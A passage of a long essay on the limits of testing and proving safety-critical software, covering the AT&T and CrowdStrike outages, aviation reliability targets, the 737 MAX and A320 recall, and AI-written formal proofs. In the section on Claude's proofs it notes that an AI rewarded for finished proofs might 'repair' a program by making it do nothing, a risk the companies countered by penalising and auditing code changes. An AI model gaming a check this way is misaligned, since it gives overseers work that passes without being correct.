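The failure lasted about nine hours, until 11:30 at night. Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, reported that 83 million of the 148 million calls dialled that day went through, so 65 million were lost. Burke puts the loss at more than 50 million calls, and Sterling, in *Crashing The System*, at some 70 million. Losing half of all calls for nine hours is roughly equivalent to losing all of them for four and a half, which would use up more than a century of the downtime that AT&T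 allowed a switch.

Engineers first tried their standard procedures, which didn't work. They then suspended signalling traffic on the backup links, so fewer messages reached the processors, and the network stabilised. The next day they replaced the December update with the previous program.

### Why tests of single switches missed it

AT&T had tested the update rigorously in laboratories. To trigger the fault there, testers would have had to take a neighbouring switch out of service, bring it back, and send two calls from it a few thousandths of a second apart. If they had, they would have seen one processor restart and its partner take over, as the designers intended after a fault.

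The collapse could occur only in a network. If each switch, on returning to service, knocks out three others on average, one failed switch leads to three, then nine, then 27, and after one more round most of the network is affected. If the average is below one, the disturbance dies away. The average depends on traffic. Halving the number of messages makes close pairs of messages about four times rarer, which would cut the average from three to 0.75 or less. Reducing the message load could therefore stop the failure even though the fault was still there. Testing a single switch in a laboratory cannot measure this average, because there are no other switches for it to knock out.

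A month of real use, including the busy Christmas season, had not revealed the problem either. The 114 switches had run for 30 days, a total of 3,420 switch-days. If failures on different switches were independent, the 3/n rule would have put the chance of a failure below about one in 1,100 per switch per day. But for a collapse of the whole network there had been only 30 daily trials, enough to show only that the chance was below about 10% a day. According to AT&T, there were fewer calls on the day of the failure than on a normal Monday.

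*TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note advertising a software-testing tool, argued that better testing would probably have caught the mistake. It claimed that nobody could have run the faulty branch and checked the result, because the abnormal behaviour would have been obvious. The argument is strong for this fault, since tools can list the branches that no test has reached, and engineers reproduced the problem in the laboratory once they knew where to look. It is weaker as a general answer, because a program can pass a test of every branch and still fail when particular events coincide. John Hertzog of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990) that testers have almost no chance of covering every situation such a complicated network could meet.

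The telephone companies' long experience did not protect them from the next update either. Time magazine reported that 6.3 million customers in and around Washington lost service for up to eight hours on 26 June 1991. Investigators traced that summer's failures to signalling computers made by DSC. These were meant to route calls around minor faults, but according to NSTA, an association of science teachers, errors in the program made them send floods of false messages that crowded out the real ones. Years of use make a particular version of the software trustworthy, and each change puts some of that trust at risk.

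### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error stops the whole machine. The company updates the program itself fairly slowly, with extensive tests. It also frequently sends out small files that describe new kinds of attack, and treated these as data rather than code.

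CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to an error in a feature added in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every file left the 21st field as a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never looked up a value for it. On 19 July a new file specified something to match in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed Windows.

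CrowdStrike's program for checking this kind of file, the Content Validator, passed the new file because it compared it only with the definition, which listed 21 fields. The company's 12 automated test cases for the feature had all used a wildcard in the 21st field. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the first file of this type, but it did not run later ones through the part of Falcon that would read them.

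The update stopped more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Many crashed and restarted repeatedly because Falcon loads early each time Windows starts. A corrected file was little help to machines that crashed before they could download it. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online.

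CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the program reading past the end of the list, and made its build tools compare the two counts. Its tests now try a specific value in every field, and each new file has to run in the real program before release. These changes deal with this fault and others like it. The company also changed how it releases files, which could limit the damage from faults nobody has thought of.

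### Staged release

In a staged release, a company first sends an update to a small number of machines, often called canaries, and watches them for crashes and other problems. If they run well for a set time, it sends the update to progressively larger groups. If something goes wrong, it stops the release and restores the previous version. Many companies automate this rollback, so that a rise in crashes triggers it without a human decision. CrowdStrike's new system works this way and also lets customers choose where and when to install the files.

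This is testing under real conditions, with a limit on how many people a failure can hurt. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed the first few Windows machines quickly, and the company could have stopped there. Detecting a rarer fault requires a larger group. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000 during the trial period, a group of 1,000 will show no crashes about 90% of the time. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 30,000 machines to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

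The AT&T fault would have been harder to catch this way. Five switches with the new software might have run for weeks before receiving two calls at just the wrong moment. But when that happened, the other 109 would still have been running the old program, so the failure could not have spread through them. Staged release therefore helps even when it does not reveal a fault in time, because for a while only some machines have the fault. It gives no protection against a fault triggered by a particular date or an enemy's signal after the update has reached every machine.

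Learning from use in this way requires four things:

- frequent use, so that faults have a chance to cause failures while few machines are exposed
- early failures that people can tolerate, like a dropped call
- quick detection, so that engineers learn of a failure before the update goes further
- the ability to undo the change and return to a version that worked

A missile shield used once in a war would lack the first two completely, because there would be no earlier battles to learn from and a city could be destroyed if it failed. Operators could only partly detect faults, since they might see that warheads were getting through without knowing whether the cause was a software fault, a broken sensor or a new decoy. They might be able to reload an older program during the battle, but that version would never have been used in a war either, and reloading it would not stop the warheads that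 had already got through.

In peacetime the operators could still use staged release for the shield's daily work, such as keeping satellites in contact and tracking ordinary rocket launches. They could load an update into a few satellites and watch them for a month before updating the rest, which would catch many ordinary faults. But the code for handling a mass attack would not be used against a real one during that month, just as no file sent to customers had used CrowdStrike's 21st field before 19 July.

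## Flight-control software: failure rates too low to measure

In the Airbus A320 and many later airliners, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which work out how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A telephone company can let its customers find the last faults in its software because a dropped call does little harm, but a fault in the flight controls can kill everyone on board. Before an aircraft carries passengers, regulators therefore want to know how rarely its flight-control system will fail, and the failure rate they ask for is too low for any practical test to confirm.

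### Where one in a billion comes from

The European regulator's guidance on aircraft systems explains the target with simple arithmetic. Past records showed about one serious accident in every million hours of flight, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident due to system failures in ten million hours. To divide this allowance, they assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, a number the guidance admits is arbitrary. Each of these failures may then happen at a rate of no more than

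10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

or once in a billion hours. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

Even a target this strict would allow some accidents, because airlines fly so many hours. Ten thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, total 30 million hours. If all 100 failures happened exactly as often as the target permits, this fleet would have three catastrophic accidents a year.

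### A million years of testing

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a rate by experiment. They assumed that a program receives K inputs an hour and that each has the same small probability p of making it fail. Gusts, sensor readings and the pilot's movements determine when it will meet an input that it mishandles. The chance of at least one failure in a flight of t hours is

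1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt)

which is very close to pKt when the chance is small.

They took as their target one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion hours. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second or more. At ten a second it handles 360,000 during the flight, so p can be no more than about 2.8 × 10^-15. The average time between failures would have to be

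10 hours ÷ 10^-9 = 10^10 hours

or 1.14 million years. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait:

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could afford to test more than ten copies of a system this expensive. Their figures also understate the time needed, because they rely on a single failure, which is a poor basis for an estimate. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target would take three times as long, with no failures. The regulators' own target of one failure per billion hours would cut all these times to a tenth, but 10,000 copies would still have to run for 34 years without a failure.

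### Extrapolating from the faults already found

The failure rate usually falls as developers test software and repair the faults they find. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this decline and extrapolates from it. If the curve is right, the model might predict a very low failure rate long before anyone could observe one.

Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates of successive versions of program A1, one of six programs from an earlier experiment. The first version failed on 98% of inputs and the sixth on about 0.08%. On the fitted line, the predicted failure rate falls by a factor of about four with each repair and reaches the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so testers running ten inputs a second would wait 340,000 years on average to see it. For the six programs, the wait for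 the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The model saves little time because testers have to find the last fault that needs repair before they can remove it, and that fault causes failures almost as rarely as the target permits. Even the estimate of 340,000 years assumes the line continues to hold. Program A1's last three repairs reduced its failure rate by an average factor of only about 1.5 each. At that pace it would need about 65 more repairs to reach the target, rather than 17.

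Littlewood describes a similar slowdown in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds, and total testing time was 22 times that. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, but total testing time was 70 times that. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

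### Writing the program several times

Separate teams can also each write a program from the same specification, and the system can follow the majority of the programs' outputs. Airbus uses a related method on the A320, where two types of computer with different software can move the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down.

Suppose that each of three programs fails on one input in a million, which testers could show with about three million tests. The majority is wrong only when at least two programs fail together. If their failures are independent, the probability of this is

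3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10^-12

for each input. At one input a second, that gives about one failure in 100 million hours, from programs that each fail about every 280 hours. But if all three always failed on the same inputs, the system would fail every 280 hours too.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 130 expected if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli report that this was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and that other researchers' experiments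 confirmed the result.

When some inputs are hard for every program, two programs can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one in a million. The pair actually fails together on one in 10,000, because one input in 100 is hard and both programs fail on about one in 100 of those.

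The method can still improve reliability. Burns and Littlewood point out in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (2010) that taking the majority of three versions brought considerable benefits on average in Knight and Leveson's own experiment. But it is hard to know how much a particular system gains. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures. Testers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

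More experiments like Knight and Leveson's would not solve this problem, because researchers can only study joint failures in programs that fail fairly often. They can show that such programs do not fail independently, but they would need centuries of testing to show that very reliable programs do.

### Testing faster than real time

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for very slow systems. The testing time depends on how many inputs a system handles during its mission, so testers may be able to measure a slow system's reliability if they can try each input quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a flight-control program would still need more than a million years of testing to meet the same target, but a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years, and one that receives an input a month would need 16 days.

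Faster computers have weakened this part of the argument. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test of a control algorithm already in service, in which one ordinary processor core could run about a million cases a second. A thousand such cores would get through the 3.6 × 10^14 inputs that Butler and Finelli's target implies in about four days. Checking each answer against a specification cut the speed to 320 cases a second per core, so the same thousand cores would take 36 years, although adding more would shorten that. Ashmore still considered real-time software a hard case.

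Running tests faster does not help testers choose the right inputs. A flight-control program's output depends on what happened earlier in the flight, so a realistic trial is a whole simulated flight rather than a single input. Testers could not include the conditions behind a once-in-a-billion failure in the right proportion, because nobody has records of how often those conditions occur.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

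Engineers judge a new airliner by its test hours and by who built it and how. Bayesian statistics can take knowledge of the builder and methods into account. It starts with a "prior", which describes what someone believes about the failure rate before testing, and updates it using the test results. Littlewood and Strigini published an analysis of this kind in 1993.

In its simplest form, every failure rate λ starts out equally plausible. A system with rate λ has a probability e^(−λt₀) of running for t₀ hours without a failure, so a clean run of that length makes high rates much less plausible than low ones. Averaging over all the rates with these new weights gives the probability that the system will survive another t hours:

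t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is the even chance that Littlewood cites. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next hour is about 1 in 1,000. Reducing that chance to 1 in a billion takes about a billion hours without a failure.

A more optimistic prior gives a more favourable estimate of reliability, but the estimate then depends mostly on the prior. An engineer who already trusts a system as much as if it had run perfectly for a billion hours will learn almost nothing from another thousand, and those thousand hours will give a sceptic little reason to adopt the engineer's view.

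### A program simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood also proposed a way to multiply two modest probabilities without assuming that programs fail independently. His example was Sizewell B, where a much simpler hard-wired system backs up the complex shutdown software. Instead of asking how often the simple system fails, he asked how likely it is to contain any design fault at all. If it has none, the two systems cannot both fail through design faults. If it has one, he assumed the worst, that it fails whenever the complex system does. This gives

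P(both fail) ≤ P(complex system fails) × P(simple system has a fault)

If the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing a fault, both will fail together no more than once in a million demands. Multiplying the two figures is easier to justify here because whether the simple system contains a fault does not depend on the particular demand. Littlewood and John Rushby later developed the argument, and Burns and Littlewood extended it to systems that run continuously, including flight controls, but only for failures to finish a calculation on time.

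The method would be difficult to use for the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. If testing shows that the complex program fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, the simple program must have less than one chance in 10,000 of containing a fault. Machine-checked proofs could raise confidence in the simple program, but they could not easily justify a probability that low. The same mistaken requirement might also affect both programs.

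Backups are also harder to use in flight controls than in reactor shutdown systems, where either channel can shut the reactor down on its own. In an aircraft, a correct backup is useless until something detects that the main program is moving the elevators wrongly and transfers control to the backup.

### What regulators check instead

Butler and Finelli called the situation "a terrible bind" because engineers had to either accept a much weaker requirement or give up on confirming the original one by experiment. Regulators kept the target for the aircraft's systems, but for the software they accept compliance with DO-178C instead of a measured failure rate. DO-178C is a standard from the American aviation body RTCA that governs how developers write and check their programs.

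DO-178C grades software by the harm its failure could do. At level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, developers have to meet 71 objectives. They must trace the code back to requirements, test every requirement, and have someone other than the author check much of the work. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts only when the aircraft is on the ground and the brakes are on, testers need a case where both are true, one where only the first is false, and one where only the second is false.

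The committee behind the previous version, DO-178B, had considered setting numerical limits on the probability of software errors. In a passage that Littlewood quotes, it concluded that no available method gave sufficiently trustworthy results. Littlewood agreed about the methods, but he objected that the standard encouraged readers to assume, without evidence he could see, that following its procedures was enough to achieve one failure in a billion hours. There was little data on how programs developed under any particular process had performed in service, and even a good average would not show that a new program was as good as the others.

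Omitting a realistic failure probability for software can also mislead engineers about the rest of the aircraft. Ashmore gives the example of a program and a mechanical part that back each other up, and a third part that can cause an accident alone. The mechanical part fails with probability 10^-2 and the third part with probability 10^-5. If analysts give the program an absurdly low failure probability, such as 10^-31, the third part appears to be the main danger. If they can justify only 10^-2 for the program, the program and the mechanical part fail together with probability 10^-4, so their joint failure is ten times as likely as a failure of the third part.

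Certification also relies on redundancy, such as spare computers and sensors, and sometimes on service history. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that a program's service history must meet the same strict conditions as test results, and warn that hidden influences can violate those conditions. In one case they describe, a developer had assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after they switched on a GPS jammer nearby.

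### Does the safety record answer the objection?

Ashmore takes the large amount of safety-critical software in use as evidence that controlled development works. Littlewood agrees that recent airliners proved as safe in service as their makers had claimed beforehand. This is good evidence that engineers can achieve very low failure rates. It does not conflict with Butler and Finelli's calculations, which concern what anyone can demonstrate in advance.

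A fleet of about 12,000 A320-family aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take some 83 years to fly the three billion hours needed to confirm the target for one unchanged version of the software. The safety record also counts accidents rather than software failures. A pilot or a backup computer may correct a software failure before it causes an accident, so the record is a better measure of the whole aircraft than of its software.

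Past success is also evidence about the development process, but each new design is only one trial of it. If 50 designs had come out of the process without a catastrophic design fault, the 3/n rule would show only that the chance of such a fault in the next one was below about 6%. Littlewood mentions the Ariane 5 rocket as a case where equally competent engineers made a mistake. Some of its software had worked well on Ariane 4. But the new rocket followed a different path on its first flight in 1996, which made a number grow too large for the space allotted to it, and the rocket broke up.

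### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX passed certification in 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, because a sensor wrongly indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

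Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise unwanted MCAS movements and counteract them. Indonesian investigators concluded in 2019 that these assumptions had followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported the same year that Boeing had tested its assumptions by reproducing the unwanted movement in a simulator, but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the instruments show conflicting speeds and altitudes, so the pilots had to deal with several alarms at once.

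In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS movement and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives.

The program had followed its requirements, so testing it against them for longer would not have revealed the problem. The one-in-a-billion target did not apply, because Boeing expected pilots to cope with unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight and so rated it "major", which is less severe than catastrophic and has a much weaker target. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not push the nose down repeatedly.

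More sensors help only if they do not fail together. The A320 family has three sensors for the same angle, but several can become blocked at once and send false readings to the software that protects the aircraft from stalling. In an earlier directive, the US Department of Transportation warned that this protection could then push the nose down continuously. It ordered airlines to equip the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) with software that better detects blocked sensors.

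### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet pitched nose-down without any command. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA, reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was switching between ELACs. The autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings (reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports, 2025).

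Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected flight-control computers (ELACs) before the next passenger flight. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) put the number of aircraft affected at about 6,000. The suspect software, version L104, was itself a safety update meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

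Radiation can change a single bit in a computer's memory, an error called a single-event upset. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, writes that Airbus found the recent software release, L104, susceptible to such upsets. Regulators had long required protection against them. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* lists several methods, including storing critical data three times so that two good copies can outvote a corrupted one. The contributor guessed that L104's developers had failed to protect some new data. Ladkin suggested in the same discussion that the hardware might differ too, since EASA's order referred to replacing the computers.

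The NTSB's preliminary findings listed the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* also listed an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor, and warned that in the worst case an unwanted elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

If L104 was vulnerable to radiation, ordinary tests on the ground could have missed the problem unless testers deliberately corrupted the data while the program ran. The service record of earlier versions did not establish L104's reliability, but it was still useful in the recall, when airlines could go back to an older version, L103+.

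## Proving software correct instead of testing it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A computer usually checks the proof. A test covers one input, but a proof can cover all of them. For example, a function that returns the larger of two 64-bit numbers, a and b, has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to try, but only two paths through its code. If a is at least as large as b, the function returns a, and otherwise it returns b. On both paths the answer is one of the two numbers and no smaller than the other, so the function is correct for every input. Loops take more work because the prover has to find a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass.

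If engineers could prove a flight-control program correct, they would not need a million years of testing. Parnas rejected this idea for missile defence in one of his 1985 essays.

### Parnas's doubts about proofs

Parnas had seen proofs only of programs "well under 500 lines" that did neat mathematical tasks. Theorem-proving software could not handle a program close to the size of the missile shield's.

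He also doubted that people could rely on a long proof. Mathematicians had published many proofs with errors, and he thought a proof tends to be reliable when it is short, polished and carefully read. A proof of even part of the shield's software would be long and complicated, and nobody but its author would read it.

Even a flawless proof needs a specification, and nobody had one for the shield. Any specification might also be wrong or incomplete, and a program could then satisfy it without doing what people expected.

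Parnas also argued that the most practical proof methods worked only for programs that do one thing at a time, while the shield would have many computers working at once. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and that attempt rested on extremely unrealistic assumptions.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a very small operating-system kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a machine-checked proof that its C code always follows a specification of how the kernel should behave. This is much stronger than showing that it never crashes. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, counted 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof left out the code that starts the kernel up and 600 lines of assembly code, which programmers write directly in the processor's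 own instructions.

According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Verification therefore covered 375 lines of C per person-year. At that rate, a program of ten million lines, the size critics often quoted for the missile shield, would take about 27,000 person-years to verify. So seL4 showed that people could verify a useful program at least 15 times longer than those Parnas had seen verified, but the effort required ruled out most software.

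It dealt better with his worry about unread proofs. The group's proof ran to 200,000 lines, enough to make a stack of paper about half a metre high. Nobody has to read it, because a program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects the proof if one does not follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that it therefore does not matter if an AI writing a proof produces nonsense along the way. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely, but they still have to read the specification and the assumptions.

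In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly. A compiler translates source code into the instructions a processor runs, and a mistake there could undo the proof. The group later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the kernel's machine code matches its C code, at least for moderate levels of optimisation. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, also described a proof that the kernel correctly controls which programs have access to what. But Trustworthy Systems still warned of possible faults in the assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of the processor's caches, which people had checked only by reading.

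### An AI writes the proofs

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic presented it as a defence against AI systems that can now easily find and exploit bugs. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines.

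The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Each fuzz test contains a harness, a short piece of code that calls some of the library's functions with those inputs. Lim and colleagues describe how the two companies turned these tests into proofs. They compiled each library and its harness into one program, with added checks that turn a hidden memory error into a visible crash. Software then generated a theorem stating that this program never crashes, and Claude wrote a proof, which the proof checker Rocq examined.

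If Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. An AI rewarded for finished proofs might "repair" a program by making it do nothing, so the companies penalised changes to the code and audited them. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzz tests are unlikely to reach.

### What one of these proofs guarantees

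The theorem is that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not establish this. Some harnesses also check that the library gives correct results, for instance by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. In those cases the proof also shows that this check succeeds for every such input.

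The guarantee applies to a program that runs a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the model gives the program a fixed amount of memory. Claude found proofs for 239 harnesses but not for some others. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. A week later, Leip (2026) announced a proof covering a complete program on x86 in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

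The proofs also assume that the hardware works. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists misbehaving hardware among the risks the proofs leave out. A proof would not have protected the A320's elevator software from radiation, because it would have assumed that memory keeps what the program stores there.

Each proof covers only the calls its harness makes, which is the most important limit. To illustrate this, Lim and colleagues built a small library with three functions, which open a block of data, read from it and close it. The harness opens the block, reads up to 64 bytes and closes it. This never causes an error, whatever the input, so the companies' method would produce a valid proof.

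But the reading function wrongly limits each request to the total size of the block instead of the number of bytes that remain. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte block and then requests 40 more, only 24 are left. The function still allows the request, because 40 is less than 64, and reads 16 bytes past the end of the block. Any ordinary program that reads in pieces could trigger this.

Lim and colleagues therefore propose harnesses that make every permitted sequence of calls, and have written them for 29 libraries. Proving them is harder, because the proof has to cover sequences of any length and the state the library keeps between calls.

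### Where verified programs still fail

The best evidence that proofs work comes from compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program requires. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proof is eight times as long as the compiler.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of three years of testing C compilers, including CompCert. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the compilers' developers.

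Csmith also found bugs in CompCert, but in parts that the proof did not cover. Some were in the unverified stage that first reads the source code. In another case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, because its mathematical model of the processor did not include that limit. Csmith found bugs in the other compilers' middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages. After CompCert's developers fixed the early bugs, the researchers used about six years of processor time looking for a program that it translated wrongly, and found none.

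A 2017 study of distributed systems found the same pattern. These are programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three that had formal proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results:

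| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Sixteen bugs in three systems are too few to compare verified with unverified software, and the researchers could only count the bugs they found. But testers can use the bugs' locations to decide where to look. The researchers wrote tests for the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and these automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

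More recent testing also supports this. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an AI-run attempt to break a compression library verified in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. In about 19 hours and more than 105 million runs, it found one memory vulnerability and four inputs that caused crashes. The most serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, not in the library.

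### A correct program with a wrong specification

Better tools can reduce the amount of unverified code around a program, but they do not correct a specification that misdescribes the world. Suppose that a missile defence has to tell warheads from decoys as they enter the atmosphere. Its sensors measure how much speed each object loses in one second. Light decoys lose 300 metres per second, heavy warheads lose 20, and the specification puts the dividing line at 50:

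if loss < 50, answer "warhead"; otherwise, answer "decoy"

A program that makes this one comparison is easy to prove correct for every number the sensor could send. Trying to prove it correct would reveal a reversed comparison, or a measurement stored in a variable too small to hold it.

The enemy then fits its warheads with small brakes, so that each slows by 60 metres per second. The program classifies them as decoys, as its specification requires, so the proof is still valid even though the defence lets the warheads through. A single trial against one of the new warheads would reveal the mistake, but the defenders don't have one to test against.

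Engineers can check a specification by experiment if they have access to the thing it describes. Alongside the work on libraries, Claude wrote a program that runs part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The proof could not show that the description matched the real Python, so the developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new version and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known special cases.

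AI can also make specifications worse if it writes them without supervision. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked an AI system to translate a deliberately false claim, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", into formal language. The right answer is 45. The system's version made x a whole number, and no whole-number power of 3 equals 5. A statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is impossible, so the false claim became a theorem that a checker would accept. The paper also cites an AI agent whose formal statements passed the computer's basic checks 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

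### What proofs could do for a missile shield

Program size is a much weaker objection to proving software correct than it was in 1985. The seL4 proof has about 27 lines for each line of C it covers. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel. AI agents wrote most of that proof, which has about 240 lines for each line of code. At those ratios, a proof of ten million lines of code would need between 270 million and 2.4 billion lines. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks. But those lines covered many separate programs, and nobody has verified a single program of ten million lines, so the ratio might be much higher for one.

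Proof checkers have resolved the objection about unread proofs, and researchers have also made progress on Parnas's narrower points. The xv6 proof uses a method designed for programs that run at the same time and share memory, though its developers had to plan the proof in detail and help design the specifications. Verdi and IronFleet come with proofs that they keep giving consistent answers when some of their computers crash. Systems of this type typically need a majority of their computers running, so a group of five can lose two but not three, and in a war the enemy would try to destroy at least three.

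A proof could still rule out some of the shield's most dangerous faults. It could show, for example, that the interceptors' table of targets never overflows, however many missiles arrive.

Parnas's objection about the specification still stands. An AI can write proofs quickly, but the proofs give the defenders no new information about decoys that an enemy has kept secret or has not built yet. The defenders would have to get that from intelligence or from watching the enemy's tests, and the enemy could change the decoys afterwards.

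## Patriot: failures in conditions the tests left out

Designers also have to guess how their own side will use a weapon. Patriot is a mobile American air defence system that has recently defended Ukraine and Qatar. A battery, its basic unit, has a radar, a control station and eight launchers for interceptor missiles. Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid being found. The Army later modified it to stop short-range ballistic missiles too. It first faced ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scuds at Saudi Arabia and Israel.

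On 25 February 1991 a Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no Patriot battery fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

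### A third of a second

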